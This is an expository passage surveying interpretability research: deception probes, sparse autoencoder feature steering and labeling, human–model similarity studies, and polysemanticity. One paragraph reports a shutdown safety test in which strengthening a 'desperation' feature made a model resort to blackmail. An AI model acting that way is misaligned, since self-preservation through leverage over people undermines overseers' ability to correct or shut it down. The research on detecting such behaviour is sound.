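The four attributes allow 16 codes, and the agreed texts fix the label for only five. Each of the other 11 could be labeled either way, so 2,048 of Watanabe's 65,536 rules fit all the labels. Half of those count the bluff as deception. Goodman made the same point with a graph on which all the measurements so far lie on a straight line. Wherever the next point falls, some curve passes through it and all the earlier ones. Knowing that the future will resemble the past in some way therefore doesn't tell us where the next point will fall.

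In practice, the training method determines which of the fitting probes is used. A support vector machine, for instance, finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. On the five agreed texts, this means counting the speaker's knowledge twice and the intention and the lack of consent once each, with a cutoff of 3. The bluff scores exactly 3, so it lies on the boundary. Another method would give a definite answer, but that answer would come from how the method selects a boundary, not from anything people had said about bluffs.

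Both probes would still score 100% with another thousand lies and honest reports. A single labeled bluff would distinguish them, but someone would first have to decide how to label it. Real probes read thousands of numbers instead of four attributes, so there are many more ways for them to fit the same labels but disagree on other cases.

### Grouping inputs by how the model uses them

Another approach is to group inputs that the model treats alike, whether or not they look alike to the auditor. On this view, the bluff belongs with the lie if the model uses the same internal feature in the same way for both. Showing this requires causal evidence, because a feature can be active on a text without affecting what the model does next.

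Researchers get this evidence by changing a feature and watching the output. In ablation, they remove the feature. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, do it like this:

1. Take the model's activations at one layer and have the autoencoder rebuild them from its features.
2. Set one feature to zero and rebuild the activations again.
3. Run the rest of the model from each version.
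4. Subtract one set of outputs from the other. The outputs here are logits, the scores the model gives to every possible next token.

Both versions come from the autoencoder, so its errors in copying the original activations don't get mixed up with the effect of removing the feature.

Researchers steer a model by strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. They often hold the feature at a high value, as they did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. If a "deception" feature contributes to deception, strengthening it should make the model more deceptive and ablating it should make the model less so.

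Simple mistakes can make these tests misleading. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) audits autoencoders on a toy model whose true features are known. Its first steering program was written as if each learned direction pointed the same way as the true feature. In one check the direction was reversed, so the program pushed the model the wrong way and measured an effect of exactly zero. An auditor who trusted that result would have concluded that the feature did nothing.

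Features that look the same may give different results on the same test. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the color of grass. Two of the active features responded to the word "green" in similar contexts and directly promoted similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature fed into others that deal with numerical color codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

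The researchers found a similar split in a safety test where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has compromising information about the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognizes the test and refuses to take part. Several features looked like "desperation" features, but only one made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened. The researchers think that this one concerns acting on desperation and the others concern talking about it, based on the features each one connects to. Auditors likewise need to distinguish a model that deceives from one that reads about fraud. These results are preliminary, and steering shows what a feature can make a model do when the feature is forced to a high value, which may not be what it does normally.

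### Labels based on inputs and labels based on outputs

If what activates a feature can differ from what the feature does, a label based on activating passages describes only half of the feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance. When the researchers amplified it, the model wrote more about war. Together, these findings suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither finding would have revealed alone.

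They compared the usual labels with two kinds of label based on the model's outputs. One method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into word scores, then lists the words the feature most promotes and suppresses. This takes a single calculation and no text. The other method amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and records which words' scores change most. For both methods, an explainer model turns the list of words into a label.

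The researchers then tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the audited model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random features, one at a time. A judge model received the label and the three sets of texts and had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

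Across features from four language models, the usual input-based labels generally did better on the input test and output-based labels did better on the output test, often by up to 15% to 30%. Combining all three methods usually gave the best results on both tests, beating the best single method by 6% to 10% on Gemma 2. So an auditor who wants to know when a feature is active should mostly trust an input-based label, and one who plans to suppress the feature should also look at its outputs.

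In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that steering with some features labeled "AI self-disclaimer" also produced a contemplative voice in a Qwen model and a collective "we" in a Gemma model. The features had this label because they were most active when a model explained that it was only an AI. The label described those inputs correctly but would have misled anyone who used it to predict the effect of steering.

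They also found three features that could substitute for each other. Suppressing any one of them did not affect unrelated tasks, but suppressing all three at the same strength made the model answer with placeholder text. An auditor who suppressed the features one at a time might therefore conclude that none of them mattered.

Statistical shortcuts can be worse than either kind of label. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected directions by the size of a coefficient and then steered with them. In four sets of results, the coefficient had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of the pairs of task and direction, meaning it predicted that steering would make an answer more likely when it made it less likely, or the reverse. The effects of steering in these tests were tiny, typically less than a tenth of a percent of the answer's probability. A second score, called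 an attribution, got the sign right for all or nearly all of the same pairs, even when the steering was stronger, so not all scores have this problem.

### When two effects count as the same

A causal test asks whether the model uses two inputs in the same way, so someone still has to define "the same way". Hoang and colleagues show how much this definition matters. They removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in next-token scores, using Gemma 2 2B and three types of autoencoder with about 65,000 features each. Features whose removal pushed the scores in one consistent direction were rare.

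They explain some of the variation by distinguishing two roles. A value-like feature carries information, such as something about Paris, that stays the same whether the text is about capitals or tourism. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the context provides. In one of their tasks, a prompt contains a string of random words followed by "enlarged", and the model has to produce "enlarged" when the string appears again. In the next prompt, the answer is a different random word.

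Removing a feature that helps the model copy a word lowers the score of "enlarged" in one prompt and of another word in the next. These effects are identical if described as "the model stops copying" but have nothing in common if compared word by word, and the measurements fit both descriptions. When Hoang and colleagues compared effects by word scores, the features linked to operations such as copying mostly had scattered effects. Value-like features had more orderly effects, although these usually still varied in several directions.

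A feature for deception might well be pointer-like. Suppressing it could make a car seller's chatbot mention the failed brakes and make a poker program reveal a weak hand, though no particular words would become more likely in both cases. An auditor who says that the feature did the same thing each time has classed both changes as "telling the truth". Another might say that the chatbot stopped deceiving a customer while the poker program merely played badly. They would again be disagreeing about the bluff, this time over the model's output. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test, the judge model makes this kind of decision whenever it matches a label to a set of texts.

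Causal tests rule out some mistakes that examining inputs can't catch, such as treating the two "green" features as interchangeable. But they can't determine which respects matter when comparing effects. Goodman saw the same problem with human behavior. If someone tells you to repeat what you just did, you may have to ask whether they mean swatting another fly or making the same dance movement.

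## How closely human and model similarity agree

Disputes about which kinds of similarity matter would cause auditors less trouble if people and models nearly always grouped things the same way. Researchers have tested this mostly with everyday objects, using pictures or words. They find that models agree with people a good deal, but usually less than people agree with each other. A model can also reach the same answer as a person for different reasons.

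### Measuring agreement with three objects

Most of these studies use the odd-one-out task. A person sees three objects, such as the suit, flamingo and car in *VICE* (2022), and picks the one least like the other two, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk when the third object is a table, because the tomato and milk are both food, but not when it is wine, which has more in common with the milk.

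The largest collection of answers comes from the THINGS project, in which 12,340 people made 4.7 million choices about pictures of 1,854 objects. To compare a network with these people, researchers infer its choices from its activations. For each pair of pictures, they multiply the two lists of activations position by position and add up the products. The pair with the highest total counts as the most similar.

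Suppose the lists had only three positions, with these invented values:

| Object | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wine | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The tomato and the milk have a similarity of 1, and each has a similarity of 0 to the table, so the table is the odd one out. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 2 and the tomato has a similarity of 1 to each, so the tomato becomes the odd one out even though its similarity to milk hasn't changed. Researchers can turn the totals into probabilities with exponentials, much as the exemplar rule does. In the first case, the probability of choosing the table as the odd one out is exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0) + exp(0)), or about 0.58.

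A model's score is the share of its choices that match people's. Guessing would score 33%, but a model can't be expected to reach 100% because people disagree. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score a model could be expected to get. In THINGS, 30 people answered the same 1,000 questions. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) predicted each person's answers from the majority vote of the other 29 and were right 67.8% of the time. So even for pictures of ordinary objects, about one answer in three differs from the majority's, and an auditor who uses "human similarity" as the standard is using the most common human answer.

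The other usual measure is the correlation between two tables of similarities, one from human judgments and one from the model, each with a row and a column for every object. In the model's table, the similarity is 1 for tomato and milk, 1 for tomato and wine, and 2 for milk and wine. If people rated the same pairs 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8, the correlation would be 0.99, because milk and wine are much more similar than the other pairs in both tables. For all 1,854 objects, the correlation covers about 1.7 million pairs.

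Both measures reduce agreement to one number. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2025) objects that such numbers hide which concepts two models share, and proposes measuring agreement concept by concept.

### The same choices for different reasons

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasons behind the choices. They took the 4.7 million human answers and generated 20 million from VGG-16, an older image classifier that psychologists and neuroscientists often use as a model of human vision. From each set, they derived a small number of dimensions that could predict the choices. Each object scores zero on most dimensions and positively on a few, which makes the dimensions fairly easy to interpret. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*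 (2026) lists 66 dimensions of this kind from human judgments, including "animal-related", "food-related", "red" and "thin or flat".

The analysis produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two raters, who didn't know which were which, judged whether each was mainly visual, mainly about meaning, or mixed. Most human dimensions were about meaning, while far more of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. It was smaller in CLIP, which learns from images paired with text.

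The two tables of similarities correlated at 0.55. The best-matched dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, but even these covered different things. The animal dimension in the human data was high for animals in general. Its closest counterpart in the network was very low for some animals and high for some cages and wire mesh, perhaps because cages and mesh often appear in photographs of animals.

An auditor could easily have missed these mismatches. Mahner and colleagues first checked the network's dimensions with standard interpretability methods, highlighting the parts of each image that mattered, generating new images to maximize a dimension, and altering colors, shapes and backgrounds. These checks largely supported the dimensions' names. The mismatches appeared only when the researchers looked for images that scored high for people and low for the network, or the reverse.

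They also removed dimensions one at a time to see which ones each choice depended on. In a sizable fraction of cases, people and the network made the same choice using different dimensions. A judge model could therefore agree with an auditor on every test passage for different reasons and then disagree on the next one, as the two probes did on the poker bluff.

The result also depends on which layer of a model researchers examine. According to *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, convolutional networks (an older design that includes VGG-16) matched people best at their final layer, while vision transformers trained on images paired with text matched best in their middle layers. A comparison at one fixed layer could therefore understate how closely either kind matches people.

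### Broad and narrow categories

A dog and a fish look very different, but both are animals. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, suspected that vision models handle such broad groupings worse than narrow ones. They collected a new set of human odd-one-out choices, called Levels, using three kinds of question. The scores here are how often models chose the same image as most people did.

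| The three images | Original models | After training on human-like choices | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Some models score higher than people because the task is to match the majority's answer, and one person often disagrees with the majority.

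The original models did well when two of the images belonged to the same category. When the images came from broadly different categories, one standard classifier scored 36%, barely better than guessing. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits that had similar textures, colors or backgrounds. But DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, came closer to human agreement on broad categories (within 5 points) than on images from a single category (8 points below). Two large multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better.

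The researchers then trained the models to be more human-like:

1. They adjusted the activations of one network, the teacher, to match human choices in THINGS. It reached 61.7%, close to the ceiling.
2. They had the teacher answer 10 million new odd-one-out questions about photographs.
3. They trained other networks to give the same answers.

Afterwards, the lizards moved closer to other animals. The models also became better at recognizing new categories from a single example in 32 of 40 tests. Human-like similarity therefore seems useful to a model as well as convenient for the people studying it. Muttenthaler and colleagues still doubt that perfect agreement is always desirable, because human judgments contain mistakes and may vary between people and cultures.

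The experiments tested only images, but the researchers suspect that language models have a similar weakness, since learning to predict the next word mainly requires telling likely words apart. If so, this could matter for a concept like deception, which covers texts as different as a seller's claim about brakes and a forged invoice.

### What refitting hides

Researchers often compare a model with people by adjusting its activations to match human choices, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did with the teacher. The adjustment multiplies the activations by the grid of weights that best predicts those choices. For a layer with 1,000 activations, the full grid has a million weights.

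Avitan and Golan tested whether the model that does best after this refitting is really the one most like the source of the answers. They used a case where they knew the source:

1. They refitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human choices and made each model's answers as variable as people's.
2. They picked one of the models and had it generate a new set of answers, as if it were the human participants.
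3. They refitted all 20 models from scratch to those answers and tested which one best predicted answers it had not seen.

The method correctly identified the model that had generated the answers less than 80% of the time when it had 4.2 million answers to learn from, and less than half the time when it had 100,000. This is better than picking a model at random, which would be right 5% of the time. But the mistakes were systematic, with one version of CLIP often ranked first when another model had produced the data. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights did not help, and adding ten more models to the comparison lowered the success rate to about 70%.

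Less flexible refitting made the models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting human choices. A high score after refitting shows that a model's activations contain enough information to reproduce human groupings, but not that the model itself groups things that way. Probes have the same problem, because a successful deception probe may have found a combination of activations that the model never uses as a unit.

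An auditor who reports agreement after refitting should also report the score before refitting. Avitan and Golan suggest testing models on questions chosen to make them disagree, which is more informative than adding more of the usual questions.

### Agreement with language models

Researchers can also ask language models directly which things are alike. Du et al. (2025) compared human choices about the 1,854 THINGS objects with choices from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now well out of date. As *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes the study, 66 dimensions were enough to summarize each group's choices. The models' dimensions, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern", were easy to interpret and aligned strongly with the human ones. They also aligned with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, including faces and places.

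*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 openly available models, with between 100 million and 42 billion parameters, to find what makes some more human-like than others. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 objects from THINGS, in the form "Which item is most similar to *x*: *y* or *z*?" The researchers used each model's answers to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space, rotated and scaled that space to fit one built from human choices, and measured how much of the human arrangement it explained.

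Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, was associated with significantly better agreement between human and model similarity. Model size had little influence. The paper is inconsistent about what else matters. Its abstract lists the size of the model's attention heads, while the caption to its main chart lists the width of two other parts of the network and the length of text the model can process.

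The effect of instruction tuning is encouraging for feature labeling, since judge models normally have this training. But some of the difference may come from the test itself, because a model that hasn't learned to follow requests may answer badly even if its activations group the objects sensibly.

Xu and colleagues represented each concept by Llama 3 70B's activations as it supplied a word for a definition. They also used these activations to predict which pictures people would choose as the odd one out. The predictions stayed below the noise ceiling, and the model seemed to diverge from people on visual dimensions. Some gap is unsurprising, since the people had seen pictures and the model had only words.

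As with typicality, agreement in a model's answers supports using it as a judge but is weak evidence about the features inside it.

### Inputs that look the same only to the model

All the tests so far use ordinary pictures or words. Metamers can reveal mismatches that ordinary inputs miss. They are physically different inputs that a system treats as the same. The term comes from the study of color vision, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical to a person. This helped show that human color vision relies on three types of sensor.

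To make a metamer for a neural network, researchers start with random noise and adjust it until the network's activations at some layer match those for a real picture. In work published in 2019 and 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues found that people often could not recognize the results when the match was at a late layer. The network could treat an image as equivalent to a photograph of a dog while a person saw only colored noise. The images that the network classed as dogs then included some that no person would, and an auditor who examined only natural photographs would not have found them.

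Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) reversed the procedure in *MAME*. They started with a real picture and changed it along directions taken from an early, a middle and a late layer of a network. Participants saw the original and the changed picture for a fifth of a second each, then one of the two again, and had to say which it was. A program adjusted the size of the change based on their answers to find the smallest change that let them tell the pictures apart.

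People were less sensitive to changes based on the early layer than to changes based on the late one. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches human vision less well in its early processing, which handles simple patterns. This doesn't necessarily contradict Muttenthaler and colleagues' emphasis on broad categories, because the two studies tested different things. Someone can notice a slight difference between two pictures and still see a dog in both. *MAME* also tested only three patterns of variation per layer, strengthening and weakening each one, in a network chosen because earlier work had found that it best approximated human metamers.

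### Whether agreement makes features easier to understand

Colin and colleagues, whose control experiment showed that people can pass a two-choice test by elimination, also examined whether features are easier to understand in models whose similarity measures agree with human judgments. They compared six vision transformers. Two, a small and a larger ViT, were trained on labeled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on broader data for general use. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone.

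The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model. To choose comparable features, they took the same 559 images for every model and selected the three features that mattered most for classifying each one. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, maps of where in each image it was active, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. They then did one of two tasks:

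- **Localizability:** click on the part of a new image where the feature should be active. A score of 50 corresponds to chance.
- **Semanticity:** describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. One score measured how well the description fitted the activating images (plausibility), and another how similar different people's descriptions were (agreement).

About 440 people took part, and the analysis used some 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

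| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT, larger | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below the larger ViT, which is the fair comparison because it is about their size. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what they were. An auditor's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore poor evidence that the label is right.

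The plausibility score also depends on whose similarity the researchers use, because another AI model has to rate whether a description fits the images. They used the same version of CLIP that was one of the six models under test, and it had the highest plausibility of the foundation models. The researchers repeated the scoring with six other image-and-text models and got broadly similar results (correlations of 0.74 to 0.94), so the choice of CLIP probably doesn't explain the main pattern.

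They then looked for properties that might explain why some models were easier to understand. They distinguished coarse similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass, from fine similarity, such as how alike two butterflies look. The table shows how strongly the six models' agreement with people on each kind of similarity correlated with their interpretability scores.

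| Human judgments used | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, THINGS | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coarse, Levels | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine, Levels | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Fine, NIGHTS (another dataset) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |

Models that shared people's broad groupings tended to have features that people could locate and describe, but sharing people's finer visual judgments didn't seem to help. The strongest predictor was how far a feature's activity was confined to a small area of the image, which had correlations of 0.91, 0.99 and 0.82 with the three scores. A feature that is active on a bird's beak is easier to name than one that is active across the whole scene.

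These correlations rest on only six models, so one unusual model could change them a lot. The paper reports the THINGS correlations as significant, with p-values of about 0.03, and the coarse Levels correlations as not significant. But with six models and no ties, an exact test on ranks requires a correlation of at least 0.886 for significance at the 5% level, and the THINGS correlations of 0.84 and 0.85 fall just short. The paper also reports 27 correlations between interpretability and other properties, so one or two could have looked significant by chance.

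The negative findings are no more secure. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to model performance. Yet plausibility had a correlation of −0.77 with performance at dividing images into labeled regions, which is a strong relationship if it is real, but six models are too few to tell. The researchers acknowledge the small sample and add that coarse agreement and confined activity may occur together, which would make it hard to know which one helps people.

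### Whether capable systems converge

Some researchers expect these disagreements to shrink as models improve. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), sufficiently powerful learning systems come to represent the world in the same way because they are all modeling the same reality. Similarly, under AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, many learning systems will settle on the same high-level categories because the structure of the world makes those categories useful. If these hypotheses are right, it matters less whose similarity an auditor uses, since the auditor, the audited model and the judge model should all arrive at much the same groupings.

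*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) reports that models that generalize better to new data are more similar to each other and match human brain activity more closely. In these models, the activations around any one input also vary in fewer independent directions, which could explain both patterns.

Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence for and against agreement in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*. They recorded the activations of 162 vision models for 22,248 pictures and summarized each model's table of picture similarities with 50 dimensions. They gave each dimension a universality score, which is near 0 if it matches other models' dimensions no better than chance and 1 if it reappears perfectly in every other model.

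Dimensions that many models shared made more sense to people. Participants labeled 1,059 representative dimensions as visual, about meaning, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal, and 80% of the most universal ones involved meaning. The more universal half of each model's dimensions correctly predicted human odd-one-out choices 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the less universal half. These results fit Colin and colleagues' finding about coarse similarity and come from many more models.

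The same study also shows that the convergence is incomplete. The highest universality score was 0.54, whereas repeating the analysis on a single model typically gave a match of 0.84. People mostly couldn't interpret the less universal dimensions, which contributed about as much to a model's similarities as the universal ones did.

Universality barely correlated with model size (0.08) or accuracy (−0.04). This counts against the claim that models converge as they become more capable, but it doesn't directly contradict the evidence from *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, because the two papers measured capability and agreement differently. Among 23 networks with the same design and training images, though, those trained to recognize objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise from pictures.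 A model trained for an unusual purpose might therefore develop unusual categories.

Even where models converge, the cause might be human choices rather than the structure of the world. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that most of their models were built for tasks people find useful. People also took the photographs and often wrote the labels or captions, so the models could have picked up human categories from these. An auditor might not mind where the shared categories came from, but it affects whether the agreement would last in a system that learned mainly from its own experience.

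Humans and models probably agree more easily about physical objects, because things like dogs and tables differ in many ways at once. Whether a poker bluff counts as deception depends on an agreement between the players, and people may disagree about whether it does. None of these studies tested concepts like deception. The closest test was by Studdiford and colleagues, who repeated their comparison of language models on 213 emotion words.

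## Features that people find mixed and the model may treat as one

Because models and people group some things differently, an auditor will sometimes find a feature whose activating passages seem to have nothing in common. The auditor can report only that they found nothing in common, which depends on the concepts they have, but the usual conclusion is that the feature is polysemantic. Zhang and colleagues point out that whether an autoencoder feature looks polysemantic depends on which human concepts researchers compare it with.

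The invented texts about deception show how this could happen. Suppose a feature is active on the outright lie, the misleading truth, the poker bluff and the actor's line, but not on the honest report or the honest mistake. In the first four texts, but not the other two, the speaker knows that the words would mislead anyone who took them at face value. The feature could be detecting just that, yet an auditor looking for deception might conclude that it mixes lying with theater.

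### Why a feature can look mixed

Some units respond to unrelated things. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) describes a neuron in an image model that responds strongly to both mazes and hairy dogs. The two activate the neuron through different circuits, or chains of connected units in earlier layers, which suggests that it isn't detecting something they share, such as dense, winding lines. The usual explanation for neurons like this is superposition. A model with more concepts than neurons can store each concept as a direction in its activations, nearly at right angles to the others. Each neuron then contributes to several concepts, which need not be related.

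In other cases, the inputs share something on the surface that people overlook because they read for meaning. The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives an example. Coffee and coffins have little in common except their first four letters, which may be what the feature detects. The paper also reports that, of the features the researchers checked, every one that was active for "cappuccino" was active only on the word's "app" token.

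A feature can also detect a real category that the observer has no name for. A comment on the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a hypothetical example using entropy, which roughly measures how many ways a system's particles could be arranged. A unit that tracks entropy would be more active when the system is warmer and when two separate gases mix, so someone who had never heard of entropy would call the unit polysemantic.

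Zhang and colleagues' letter features are a real example, although the likeness among the tokens is also superficial. For 55% of the combinations of autoencoder and letter, the feature covered almost all the tokens that began with the letter, but it covered 2.7 times as many tokens in total. It typically represented something like "the letter near the start", a category with no common name.

Even people don't all share the same categories. A feature active on every use of the English word "know" might seem unified to an English speaker. But French speakers might think it blended two concepts, because they use *savoir* for knowing a fact and *connaître* for knowing a person. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, avoids this problem by defining a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays recognizable across contexts. Under that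 definition, people can interpret only some concepts.

Whether passages look unrelated depends partly on the observer. To learn about the feature itself, researchers can test whether the model produces and uses the feature's activity in unrelated ways.

### Same word or same meaning

In April 2026, researchers measured how much of the apparent mixing comes from shared words. A neuron that is active for both a lender and a riverside may combine two concepts, or it may only detect the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two dissimilar meanings from a collection of sentences in which people had marked each word's meaning. They compared four kinds of sentence pair, illustrated here with "bank":

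| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as a lender, twice | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| Different word | "bank" and a synonym | "bank" and an unrelated word |

For each pair, they measured how similar the model's neuron activations were at the two words. In all nine models tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

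Ait Hou and Hwa then divided this gap by the full range, from pairs that shared both word and meaning to pairs that shared neither. The ratio was 0.45 for Llama 2 70B. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth, so the word itself mattered less in later layers.

This decline suggests that much of the effect comes from the input, where "bank" has the same embedding whatever it means. The paper argues that the effect is not simply inherited from the input, and that a ratio above that of the embeddings alone would show this. But the embeddings' ratio was between 0.71 and 0.88, and the ratios for GPT-2's deeper layers and for Llama 2 70B are well below that, so inheritance remains a good explanation.

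The researchers also tested whether sparse autoencoders separate a word's two meanings. They called a feature "sense-blind" if its activation differed by less than half a standard deviation between the meanings. Among the features active on these words, 18% to 32% were sense-blind in each layer of GPT-2, and 19% to 36% in Pythia-410M, another small model. A GPT-2 autoencoder with four times as many features gave nearly the same result, so adding features doesn't seem to solve the problem.

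Ait Hou and Hwa's conclusion that these features detect a word rather than a concept doesn't follow for all of them. A feature for nouns would be equally active on both meanings of "bank" without detecting that word or blending two concepts. One of their examples, a GPT-2 feature automatically labelled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", was sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "win", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. The label is clearly wrong, but those words don't share a form either. The 18% to 36% figures are therefore the share of features that ignore a difference in meaning, and the share that detect particular words could be much lower.

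In a more direct test, researchers looked for neurons that were reliably active for one word and not for others, and used them to correct a standard polysemanticity score. Averaged across layers, the correction removed the flag from 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons originally flagged, which the researchers describe as a conservative lower bound. Shared words therefore explain some apparent mixing, but most of the flagged neurons still need another explanation.

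### Giving one feature several descriptions

If a feature responds to several things, a single label will leave some of them out. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, instead give each feature five descriptions:

1. Run the audited model over a large body of text and collect 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of the feature's activations.
2. Represent each excerpt by an embedding from a separate model, and use k-means to sort the excerpts into five clusters.
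3. Show a language model the 20 excerpts in each cluster that activate the feature most, and ask what they have in common.

PRISM then compares the five descriptions with each other, again using embeddings. If their average similarity is low, it counts the feature as polysemantic.

Earlier researchers had labeled one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly responding to a single concept, but PRISM's descriptions of it included both quantities and indefinite articles. These may be more similar than they look, since "a" and "one" both indicate how many, and French uses *un* for both. The clusters and the final score both depend on how the embedding model measures similarity, so a high polysemanticity score mainly shows that this model rates the feature's inputs as dissimilar. PRISM might well describe the feature in the deception example as "sales fraud", "card games" and "stage dialogue", and leave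 out what the speakers have in common.

To test the descriptions, the researchers had a language model write ten texts to fit each one. They then measured how often such a text activated the feature more strongly than a random text did, where 0.5 is chance.

| Units described | Earlier method, one description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
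| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Autoencoder features, GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Autoencoder features, Gemma | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues say that PRISM's best description did better than the earlier methods for every model, but their own figures show that it did worse for Gemma. Picking the best of five descriptions also gives PRISM five chances to succeed. The extra descriptions seem to capture something that single labels miss in neurons, but they added nothing on this measure for autoencoder features, perhaps because the autoencoder had already separated many of the mixtures.

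The number five is also arbitrary, since a feature gets five descriptions whether it has one meaning or eight. In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues criticize methods that fix the number of clusters in advance. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead breaks explanations into their smallest parts, groups the parts that match, and revises the results according to how well they predict the neuron's activity.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

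Clustering the activating passages can't show why they activate the same feature. For that, researchers need to change the inputs or look at how the feature connects to the rest of the model.

| Test | Unrelated contents | Surface likeness | Unnamed category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | Feature stays active | Feature becomes inactive | Feature stays active |
| Try new inputs that fit a proposed rule | No single rule works | A rule about spelling or appearance works | A rule about the content works |
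| Trace what activates the feature | Separate units for each content | Units that detect the form | Often shared units |
| Change the feature and watch the output | A different effect for each content | Effects follow the form, whatever it means | A similar effect throughout |

The second test is useful for a well-known neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *what are polysemantic neurons* considers whether such a neuron might detect something the two share, such as sleekness. If it did, it should also respond to dolphins and polished shoes, and respond less to shaggy cats. Researchers can also edit the images directly by swapping patches between them. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025), patches that matched what a neuron seemed to detect raised its activation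 significantly more than mismatched patches or patches from random places.

*DUNE* (2026) uses the third test, splitting a neuron into subunits according to which earlier units activate it. One neuron in a small Gemma model responded to both web styling code and conversational prose, and the method split it into 24 subunits, some with clearer patterns. Another responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, even though it had scored 0.93 on an automatic interpretability test before the split, so a good score for one description doesn't rule out a mixture.

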